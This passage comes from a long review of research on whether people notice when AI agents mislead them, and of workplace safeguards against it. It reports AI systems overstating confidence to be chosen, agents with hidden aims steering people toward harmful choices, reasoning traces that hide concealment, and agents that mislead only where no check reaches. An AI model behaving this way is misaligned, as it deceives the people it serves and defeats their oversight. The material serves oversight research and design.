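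For the first ten rounds, the AI was honest and right 75% of the time. From round 11, it deliberately gave wrong answers in some rounds without telling the players. The researchers tested two versions that chose differently when to mislead. Average scores fell with both, but the fall was statistically significant only for the 13 teams with the more damaging version (*p* < 0.01, against 0.12 for the other 12 teams). With that version, the points teams put behind the AI's answers also fell steadily. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that teams learn to distrust the AI, but too late to prevent the damage.

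That conclusion is plausible, though no team in the experiment had an honest AI for all 25 rounds. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the lower scores, because accuracy did not fall overall in the rounds for which the paper reports it by difficulty. But the teams also lost the AI's help. The same figures suggest that the players were right only about 42% of the time, so even a team that stopped trusting the AI at once would have scored less without it. Distrust of the AI also did not clearly lead teams to back their best player instead.

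### How a good record slows distrust

To describe how trust changes, Musaffar and colleagues adapted a model from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. It treats trust, *t*, as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two quantities:

t ~ Beta(1 + w_s n_s, 1 + w_f n_f)

Here n_s and n_f are the numbers of successes and failures the person has seen, and w_s and w_f are the weights the person gives to each. Average trust is the first quantity divided by the sum of both. Suppose failures count twice as much as successes, so w_s = 1 and w_f = 2.

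| What the person has seen | Distribution | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
| 8 successes, 2 failures | Beta(9, 5) | 0.64 |
| 2 more successes, 3 more failures | Beta(11, 11) | 0.50 |

In the last five rounds the agent was right only 40% of the time, but its earlier successes keep trust at 0.50. Trust falls more slowly when the record is longer. After eight successes and two failures, two more failures in a row bring trust down to 0.50, but after 80 successes and 20 failures, it takes 20 in a row. If the bookkeeper's trust worked like this, an agent that had served her well for years could mislead her many times before her trust in it fell to the level she would give a stranger.

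Guo and Yang tested the original model on 39 people who worked with simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each. For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did. The model closely matched many participants' ratings, but some people's trust swung up and down, and a few reported almost none throughout. The model was worse at predicting how the trivia teams would divide their points, with larger errors than assuming equal shares. The version Musaffar and colleagues used also starts everyone's trust at 0.50, whereas the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments trusted the AI from the start.

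The model still helps show what learning requires. Guo and Yang assume that the agent's ability stays constant and that people see the outcome straight away. But an agent may perform well at first and mislead people later, and in much office work people don't see the outcome until later.

### Why an agent might overstate its confidence

A person who can't check an agent's work might ask how confident it is. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why the answer may be unreliable if the agent gains from being chosen. In its example, a software engineer receives a series of feature requests. For each, she can write the code herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay a fee, which is less of a burden, to an agent that may fail. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. It earns the fee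 whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

The engineer should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above

1 − (effort − fee) / value of the finished task

As an invented example, suppose a task is worth 100 to a user, she values the effort of doing it herself at 40, and the agent's fee is 10. She should then delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 70%. If she believes that the agent always reports honestly, she will put any failure after a high-confidence report down to bad luck. The agent can therefore claim high confidence on a task it expects to fail, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty. Her belief in its honesty gives it an incentive to overstate its confidence, so honest reporting cannot last.

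Concern for its reputation restrains the agent only partly. If one more failure would end the user's trust, an agent that cares enough about future fees overstates its confidence only some of the time. If her trust would survive the failure, it overstates whenever it can. The agent can also hide evidence, because the user sees whether it succeeds only when she delegates the task. An agent that expects to fail might report low confidence, lose the job and avoid a visible failure, although in the model this benefits the agent only if she already thinks that most agents are dishonest.

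Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They also gave it real mathematics questions. Its average confidence was about 10 percentage points above its accuracy when they simply asked how confident it was, and 19 points above in the game. The average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers also fell from 29 points to 14 in the game, which made its confidence a worse guide to which answers were right.

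The user in these runs was a formula that updated its beliefs perfectly, not a person. The researchers calculate that a user who took the agent's overstated reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. These results are about incentives, and real people could lose more or less.

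### Whether visible errors limit the harm

The more often an agent misleads people, the sooner it will plausibly lose its influence over them. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, argue that people hesitate to use an AI again after a few conspicuous errors, and it can't mislead people who don't use it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites evidence that noticeable errors can sharply reduce trust, though later corrections may partly restore it. The results with feedback support this argument. When students were sure of their own answer, they largely stopped following the advisor that was always wrong, and the trivia teams gradually moved their points away from the AI's answers.

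But the argument depends on the errors coming early enough and on people noticing them. Fan and colleagues themselves note that people often accept suggestions on low-risk tasks without looking closely, and that deadlines push them to skip checks. They add that people relax if an AI is accurate on the first few tasks, and can then miss a serious error. Even self-limiting harm can be severe. If the first misleading report leads the bookkeeper to send a large payment to a fraudster, distrusting the second report does little to help her firm.

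People may not change their view of an AI much even when they see every error it makes. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who worked with a simulated AI assistant. The tasks, described in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), were grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Their estimates did not change in 67.3% of trials.

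People can learn from a trial and still report the same estimate of the AI's accuracy. Someone who expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, and gives that expectation as much weight as ten earlier trials, should move to only about 73% after a success and 64% after a failure. People who round their answers could easily report no change after a success, and Biswas and colleagues stress that an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the belief stayed the same. People were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from what they expected. But those who never changed it ended further from the AI's true accuracy than everyone else (30 points off on average, against 21), although both groups had started about equally far away.

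The counter-argument therefore holds best when an agent is often wrong, people soon notice its errors, and no single error is very harmful. It is much weaker when the agent is usually right and misleads people only occasionally.

### Which jobs supply the feedback

In some work, people get prompt and fairly clear feedback. A programmer can run the code, and a warehouse worker sent to an empty shelf knows at once that the stock list is wrong. But this feedback may cover only part of the job. In the case Yang and colleagues describe, the agent sent the work to the wrong place even though all 225 tests passed.

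In other tasks, feedback on an agent's advice comes late, is hard to interpret or never comes. Jones and colleagues give financial, dietary and career advice as examples where results take a long time. The outcome of a job application or business decision depends on so much else that a failure is only weak evidence that the advice was bad. Historical, interpersonal and political questions may never have a settled answer. Feedback can also be one-sided. For example, a manager who rejects a candidate because of an agent's misleading summary will probably never learn how well that person would have done the job.

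Bookkeeping has several of these problems at once. An underpaid supplier will soon complain, but one paid twice may say nothing until an audit. If nobody complains, the bookkeeper may mistake a false report for a correct one. In the Beta example, her trust was 0.64 after eight successes and two failures. If the agent then misleads her ten times and she counts each report as a success, her trust rises to 0.79.

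Her firm could provide the missing feedback by having someone compare a random sample of invoices with their purchase orders and tell her the results. The check has to be independent of the agent, since a compromised agent could falsify its own record. Biswas and colleagues suggest testing whether running totals change people's beliefs more than results shown one at a time. A report that 11 of the last 200 invoices were never checked may be harder to dismiss than a report of a single missing comparison.

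## Checking how explanations and persuasion affect judgment

An agent that gives reasons should be easier to check than one that gives only an answer. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent reports that it skipped eleven invoices because they were credit notes and the firm's policy exempts credit notes from comparison with purchase orders. She can dispute that reason if she knows the policy has no such exemption or recognises one of the eleven as an ordinary bill. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which honest explanations helped people judge whether information was true and made them less likely to overrely on AI.

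*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI advice without improving the decisions that people and AI made together. A language model can also write a fluent case for almost any answer, so a wrong answer may not come with a visibly bad explanation.

### Plausible reasons for wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested how much people trust a persuasive case for a wrong answer. The researchers recruited 205 people from an American university and Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each 40 multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as medicine, business and law. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. For each wrong answer, a language model had written the most persuasive explanation it could in a style the researchers chose.

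One sample question is what keeps food out of the larynx when we swallow. The AI answers that the epiglottis moves upward. It compares the epiglottis to "a smart lid" over the airway and cites a well-known physiology textbook, with its ISBN. The epiglottis actually folds down over the airway.

Participants rated their trust in each explanation from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating. Fan and colleagues then calculated what they call the *trust miscalibration gap*. For a question *q* and a style of explanation *s*, it is

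ΔT(q, s) = E[T(q, e_A(s))] − E[T(q, e_B)]

Here T is the trust rating, e_A is the explanation for a wrong answer, e_B is the explanation for the right one, and E is the average across people. We hope for a negative gap. For example, if people rated wrong answers 2 on average and right answers 6, the gap would be −4. A gap of zero means people trusted both equally, and a positive gap means they trusted the wrong answer more.

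| Main reason for the rating | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Attitude to AI | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |
| All ratings | 4.43 | 4.81 | −0.38 |

People cited the explanation as their reason for about 65% of their ratings, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases, their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by 0.06, which could easily be chance. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on an explanation can't detect that the answer is wrong.

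That conclusion is too strong, because participants sorted themselves into these groups after seeing the answer. Someone who knows how the epiglottis works will probably give the wrong answer a low rating and choose "own knowledge" as the reason, so the explanation group loses a successful detection. The cases left in that group are mostly ones where people had little besides the explanation to judge by, so a near-tie is unsurprising. Across all ratings, people trusted right answers more, but only by 0.38 points. The paper describes the overall gap as positive, but its averages show it was negative.

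Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, which is also unlike ordinary work. Participants who sensed how often the agent was wrong may have rated its right answers lower too, which would narrow the gap. If an agent is usually right, people might instead rate its occasional wrong answers higher than participants did here.

Participants did not have to act on an answer, and trust ratings poorly predict what people do. The survey also asked how much they trusted the explanation, so someone could give a well-written explanation a 5 and still choose a different answer in an exam. The paper is unclear about whether the right answers came with explanations in the same styles or with plain ones. If they were plain, the gap partly reflects the effect of citations and formatting rather than people's failure to notice errors.

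### Difficulty, citations and tone

The results by difficulty are more informative because they don't depend on the reasons people gave. A language model rated each question's difficulty.

| Difficulty | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 |

People trusted right answers much more than wrong ones on easy questions, but trusted wrong answers slightly more on hard ones. This is most likely because fewer people knew enough about the hard questions to check the explanation. If the same holds at work, explanations will mislead people most on the tasks they most want to delegate.

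Trust also varied by subject. People trusted wrong answers more than right ones in health and medicine (5.10 against 4.76) and in business and management (5.07 against 4.56), but at least a point less in mathematics, law and history. Fan and colleagues suggest that people are easier to mislead in factual subjects, where an explanation can sound authoritative. But history is also a factual subject, so the individual questions may have mattered more than the subjects.

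Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone worked better than flattery or sympathy. In the most persuasive combination, which used step-by-step reasoning, citations, a neutral tone and visual formatting, wrong answers scored 0.91 points higher than right ones. But the ranking of combinations is uncertain because each of the 126 possible combinations received only about 45 ratings of wrong answers on average. Equations and proofs, which the researchers used only for mathematics and logic, appear in five of the ten most persuasive combinations and in all ten of the least persuasive.

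Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) also found that citations raise trust, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted its answers, which had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the links came from other people's questions and were unrelated to the answer. These random citations still raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

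Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though Ding and colleagues counted hovering the mouse over a citation to see the web address as checking. A citation that nobody opens mainly makes the answer look better. When people did check random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one with no citations (7.55 against 7.73 out of 10). Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

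Repeated exposure to wrong answers made people only slightly warier. In the study by Fan and colleagues, average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, and people's rating of an explanation hardly depended on whether the previous answer had been right. Participants do not seem to have received feedback, and without it people are slow to learn that an advisor is unreliable.

The paper also reports that trust fell to about 2 after people detected ten wrong answers in a row. But it counts any rating from 1 to 3 as a detection, so the longest runs probably come from people who rated almost everything low. It also reports a matching recovery after ten right answers in a row, which can't be literally true because each person saw only ten right answers, in random order among 30 wrong ones.

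### Whether false explanations beat honest ones

The earlier study by Danry and colleagues concluded, more alarmingly, that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones. Its 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". They then saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, such as "This is TRUE", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the verdicts were deceptive.

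Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than a deceptive verdict alone. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and the deceptive explanation supported it with details of a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. Explanations persuaded people less when the reasons did not logically support the verdict, but this may be little help with newer models, whose explanations probably have fewer obvious gaps.

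The comparison with honest explanations is less secure. People who already lean towards the truth have little room to move further towards it, so an honest explanation could change their ratings less even if it were just as convincing. At least one item also seems to have been labelled the wrong way round. The paper gives "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true trivia statement, and it labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. This error alone could not produce the whole result, because it affects only one of 28 trivia items and the headlines were a separate set.

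Later work supports the narrower finding that explanations make wrong answers more persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Showing people sources, or inconsistencies in the answer, made them rely less on the wrong ones. In the ratings collected by Fan and colleagues, false explanations had an advantage only in some conditions, such as hard questions.

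### Agents with a hidden aim

In these studies, people read a single explanation. An agent can also persuade someone over a whole conversation, and *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial. Each of the 233 participants worked through three hypothetical decisions, either about purchases or about personal difficulties. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an agent for at least ten turns.

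The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three agents, all based on GPT-4o. The first was neutral and aimed to help the participant. The second had a hidden aim to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. All three had access to the participant's personality test scores.

| Decision | Agent | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option |
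|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Purchase | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Purchase | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Personal | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Personal | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Personal | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper measures these differences with Cohen's *h*. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. For moves to a harmful option, *h* was between 0.64 and 0.68 in all four comparisons with the neutral agent. For moves to the best option, it was 0.73 and 0.77 for purchases, and 0.42 and 0.38 for personal decisions. The abstract gives 35.8% rather than 28.3% for the neutral agent's harmful purchases, but the published effect sizes fit the lower figure.

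The list of tactics made almost no difference to people's choices, but it did make them more likely to suspect the agent when the decision was a purchase. About 29% of people who talked to the agent with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those who talked to the agent with only a hidden aim. At least three-quarters of participants in every group still found their agent helpful.

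The purchases resemble decisions at work. Choosing a fitness tracker from four options, with written requirements and a maximum budget, is similar to choosing a supplier. Participants could have found reasons in the descriptions to reject two harmful options, because one cost more than the budget allowed and the other had subscription fees that would eventually exceed it. But the products had no names, so participants couldn't look them up. At work, someone could usually look up a product or ask a colleague, and a large purchase might need a second signature. Participants also had no money at stake and were playing a customer whose needs the researchers had invented, so they may have changed their minds more easily than a real buyer would.

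The personal decisions are further from most office work. They concerned low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work, and the harmful options were responses such as withdrawing or blaming oneself. The case about criticism could matter to a manager who asks an agent how to handle a complaint. But the personal decisions have little bearing on the bookkeeper's invoices, because no document can settle how to respond to a friend in the way a purchase order can settle whether an invoice is right.

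### Whether visible reasoning helps

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, could expose an agent that is deceiving its user. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a trace in which the model writes that it is hiding information from the user and plans a cover story. But in another, the model describes the concealment as offering "a different perspective", which a reviewer could easily miss.

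A reasoning trace can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) planted hints in questions and ran more than 9,000 tests on 11 models. The models almost never mentioned the hints in their reasoning, although they said they had noticed them when asked directly. Requiring them to report hints made them report some that didn't exist. They followed hints about the user's preferences most often but mentioned them least often.

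A correct answer can come with invalid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found invalid reasoning in 31.6% of correct answers to its hardest mathematics problems, which the researchers had designed so that software could check every step.

Palod and colleagues tested whether traces help people judge answers they can't check themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation.

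| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Cases for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |

If we count each rejection as flagging an answer as wrong, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.57 with the full trace, 0.54 with the cases for and against, and 0.16 with no explanation. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the cases for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full trace differed from those who saw both cases mainly in their criterion, accepting more right and wrong answers. With only about 100 wrong answers per group, many of the differences could be chance. The wrong answers were also ordinary mistakes,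 not attempts to deceive.

People were poor judges of which explanations revealed the AI's reasoning. 83% of the time, they said the one-sided case helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said the same of the actual trace 56.5% of the time. Major AI companies often show users only a summary of the trace, so a reviewer may not have the original.

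Making an AI's reasoning easier to follow may not be enough to help people judge its answers. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) split solutions to mathematics problems into self-contained steps that people could check one at a time. The 37 people who used this format found it easier and more useful than the 43 people in the other group found ordinary reasoning. But they judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The new format made the solutions about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

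None of these experiments showed people the raw reasoning of an agent that was trying to deceive them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) came closest. Its 488 participants asked an agent for advice on a topic they were unsure about, such as managing money, and the agent secretly steered them towards a harmful view. Before each reply, the agent planned which manipulative tactic to use, if any. After the third reply, 238 of the participants saw a warning that the agent could be manipulative. They then saw labels on manipulative replies and explanations of the hidden aim behind them, both based on the agent's plan.

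On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim without the labels and 3.3 points with them. This is a large effect, but the study had no honest agent for comparison, so it could partly reflect the labels making people suspicious of the chatbot in general. The labels also depended on an accurate plan, which a deceptive agent at work might not supply. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to find the tactics from the conversation alone, its labels agreed with those of two human judges little more often than chance, though the judges agreed only moderately with each other.

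### What to ask of an explanation

A reviewer should ask whether the claims in an explanation can be checked without relying on the agent. The bookkeeper's agent claimed that the eleven invoices were credit notes and that the firm's policy exempts credit notes. She can check the first claim against the suppliers' original emails and the second against the firm's copy of the policy. She shouldn't rely on the agent's quotations or on files it could have changed. If the agent had written only that "a detailed review found the remaining items to be low risk", the explanation might have sounded sensible, but she would have had nothing to check.

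People rarely ask for evidence unprompted. In the conversations with labels that Smith and colleagues analysed, only 21 of the 1,927 messages from participants asked for sources or proof. The share is still below 2% when messages sent before the first warning are excluded. A firm could therefore require its agents to cite evidence for each important claim, and its reviewers to open some of it. Reviewers also need to read enough of a source to check whether it supports the claim, since a false answer about the epiglottis can cite a real textbook.

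Checking each claim will not reveal what the agent has left out. Mirsky and colleagues point out that an agent can change someone's decision by choosing which facts to disclose, even if everything it says is true. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, the agent with a list of tactics chose to fabricate information in only 3.9% of its replies about purchases. It relied far more on pleasing the user and diverting attention, which a fact-check would not catch.

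The bookkeeper therefore also needs evidence beyond what the agent chose to show her. She can check the accounts system to see how many invoices arrived and how many have a matching purchase order. If 412 arrived and 390 have a match, 22 do not. The agent's explanation for eleven of those may be entirely true, but it leaves the other eleven unexplained.

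## Choosing safeguards for work done with agents

The bookkeeper can't check everything her agent reports, so her firm has to decide which reports to check, and then what would help her catch more of the misleading ones.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the report is misleading, d is the chance that the check catches a misleading report, L is the loss that catching it would prevent, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose 2% of an agent's payment reports are misleading and each would cost the firm $10,000 if missed. A bookkeeper who can only read the reports closely might catch 25% of the misleading ones, so each check is worth up to 0.02 × 0.25 × $10,000 = $50. If the firm gives her better sources, such as the suppliers' original invoices, and d rises to 80%, each check is worth up to $160.

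The cost of a check should include false alarms. If the check also flags 10% of honest reports, and each false alarm takes $200 of staff time to sort out, that adds about $20 to the average cost per check. A check that provides $50 in benefit is then worthwhile only if its other costs are below about $30.

The rule misleads when nobody knows p. Firms tend to estimate p from the deceptions they have found. Suppose a firm checks 1,000 reports and catches five that are misleading. If its checks catch only 25% of misleading reports, about 20 were misleading and p is 2%. A manager who takes p to be 0.5% will value each check at $12.50 instead of $50, so poor checks make checking look unnecessary. Multiplying L by the share of checks that catch something is safer, because that share already equals p × d. Even if 100 checks catch nothing, the true share could still be as high as 3%, which would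 make each check worth $300.

It also misleads if the agent behaves differently when people check it. Suppose the bookkeeper checks every payment above $5,000, and the agent misleads her only about smaller ones. Her checks catch nothing, so by the rule she should stop, but the agent might then start misleading her about large payments too. She would get a fairer estimate by checking a random sample of payments of every size, chosen after the agent has reported. With a compromised agent, p and L also tend to rise together, because a fraudster has most to gain from the largest payments. Multiplying their averages then undervalues checks on those payments.

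### Stating the agent's accuracy

The easiest safeguard to provide is telling people how often the agent is right. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 545 Americans and transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five, and the researchers told about half of the participants how many.

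| AI's accuracy | Participants knew it | Switched to the AI's guess | Final accuracy | Change from own guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 26% | −5 points |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | +0.4 points |
| 40% | No | 24% | 38% | −2 points |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 44% | +2 points |
| 60% | No | 25% | 48% | about +10 points |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 46% | about +10 points |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time, and relied on the good and bad versions about equally. Those who knew relied less on the two worse versions. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that knowing the AI's accuracy protects people from a poor advisor. With the worst version, though, both groups ended up equally accurate. The benefit appears only when each group's final answers are compared with its own first guesses, which happened to be better in the group that didn't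 know.

People also made poor use of a good advisor. Always following the version that was right 60% of the time would have given a score of 60%, but people who knew its accuracy scored only 46%. Knowing an agent's accuracy helps people less if they overestimate their own, and this group was about 60% confident in guesses that were right only about 37% of the time.

A single accuracy figure for an agent can hide where its errors are, for example in foreign-currency invoices. If staff accept the agent's work equally often on the tasks it does well and the tasks it does badly, the figure isn't helping them, and the firm should try giving them a separate figure for each kind of task.

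### Confidence scores and a trivia tournament

An agent could instead state its confidence in each answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) uses two trivia tournaments to study how people respond to such scores and when they let an agent act alone. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in all, played 24 games with 16 agents they knew only by nicknames.

On some questions, an agent could answer for its team without asking, and a wrong answer could cost points. Teams that distrusted an agent could mute it for the rest of the game. The researchers estimate that muting helped eight of the nine teams, and that teams captured 79% of the gain available from perfect timing. But 73% of the muting decisions came too late and 18% too early. The early decisions came 9.8 questions too soon on average, so teams sometimes gave up on an agent after a few bad answers. (The researchers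 also report that the average decision came 3.4 questions too early, which doesn't fit these figures.) Teams learned which agents were good, since they tended to pick the better performers for later games.

On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 59.4% for a randomly chosen agent.

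Confidence scores contributed little to this success. When two agents were asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one gave carbon with 93% confidence and the other gave nitrogen, the right answer, with 87%. Teams cited the scores in only 2.2% of decisions and were right in 52.3% of those, compared with 92.4% when they used their own knowledge. More often, they followed the agents when both agreed. The paper reports that this never failed, but also that teams abandoned right answers more than 10% of the time when both agents agreed on a wrong one.

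The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4.1, and newer models may estimate their own accuracy better. But they may also overstate their accuracy if they gain from being chosen, as in Arghal and colleagues' model. A firm can compare the scores with its own records. If reports marked 95% are wrong as often as those marked 80%, it should stop showing the scores.

### Answering before seeing the advice

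Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people must think before they can accept advice, for instance by giving their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several versions with 199 people, who looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut the most carbohydrate. In one version, they had to wait for the AI's suggestion, which gave them time to form their own view. The simulated AI was right for about 75% of the meals.

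| Help | Chose the right ingredient, all meals | Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with explanations | 56% | 8% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the rate at which people followed wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%, without making them less accurate overall. But it recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by getting wrong advice.

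Later evidence is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained an error. Some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The abstract reports that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most. However, they did significantly better than the what-if questions but not significantly better than no questions, and in the paper's adjusted analysis they made people's feedback less accurate than no questions did. One possible reason is that participants had read and rated the draft before the questions appeared, so they were defending or revising a view that the AI had shaped.

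A stricter approach keeps the person's and the AI's judgments separate throughout. In *Beyond AI advice*, a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than letting people accept or reject the AI's advice, because people are poor at telling right advice from wrong. It takes more staff time, and it can't catch an error that the person and the AI share.

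Forcing people to answer first can also become a formality. In the tournament, teams had no answer or little confidence in theirs about half the time, and in 96.3% of those cases they adopted an agent's answer. If staff start entering their first answers within seconds, or those answers become less accurate, the step has stopped working. The bookkeeper could write down how many invoices usually lack a purchase order before she reads the agent's report that none do.

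### Sources that make checking cheaper

Links to sources can both lower c and raise d. For example, the assistant in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives citations with its recommendations on court cases. Court staff typically spend about four minutes on each case, so they need to get straight to the right passage.

In the tournament, players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation cited specific clues in the question. Gor and colleagues also compared the features that predicted a right answer with those that predicted which answers players would choose. Coherent reasoning was a good sign of a right answer, but players were drawn to quotations and familiar wording. Grounding in evidence was among the best predictors of both correctness and players' choices. These are correlations, so agents that cited evidence may simply have been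 better.

Links to sources don't help if nobody opens them, and people checked the citations for fewer than 10% of answers in Ding and colleagues' study. If the bookkeeper opens a source 10% of the time, and opening it catches 80% of misleading reports, then d is 8%. In the earlier example, this reduces the value of the safeguard from $160 to $16 per report. A firm can count how often staff open sources before they approve something. It could also require them to open at least one source for any payment above a certain size.

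### Spot checks that provide feedback

Independent checks of randomly chosen invoices can show the bookkeeper whether the agent's work is correct. People in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed this kind of feedback before they relied less on a bad advisor.

If the agent skipped eleven of the 412 invoices, a random sample of 25 has about an even chance of including at least one of them. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 100. If the agent changed a single supplier's bank account, however, even a sample of 100 has only a 24% chance of including that invoice. Random samples are good for learning how often an agent misleads people, but they are poor for preventing a rare and very large loss, so the firm should also check every case of the dangerous kind, such as every changed bank account.

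Feedback has failed if the bookkeeper hears that a sample went badly but keeps approving similar reports at the same rate. Reporting the results by type of invoice might help, because it shows her where to look. The checks should continue even after the agent seems to have proved itself, because feedback in the same experiments also made people easier to mislead once an advisor had a good record.

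### A second agent arguing the other side

An agent trying to get its report accepted can leave out inconvenient facts, and an opposing agent has a reason to raise them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared people who heard from two opposing advisors with people who heard from one advisor that might be arguing for the wrong answer. These judges answered questions about a story. They chose the right answer more often with two human advisors than with one, but no more often with two AI advisors than with one. The AIs quoted the story less than half as often as the humans did and tended to repeat themselves.

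More recent experiments with better models have had more success. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 in 448 sessions of each kind. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each participant judged only one question. Their experiments had 507 participants in total.

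| Experiment | Accuracy with one advisor | Accuracy with two opposed advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Story, human advisors (2023) | 74% | 84% |
| Story, AI advisors (2023) | 80% | 78% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025), before → after | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Science and technology (2026), before → after | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The group in the last row gained 16 points, but it started ten points below the group with one advisor. The final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, come from groups of roughly 92 and 80 people, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

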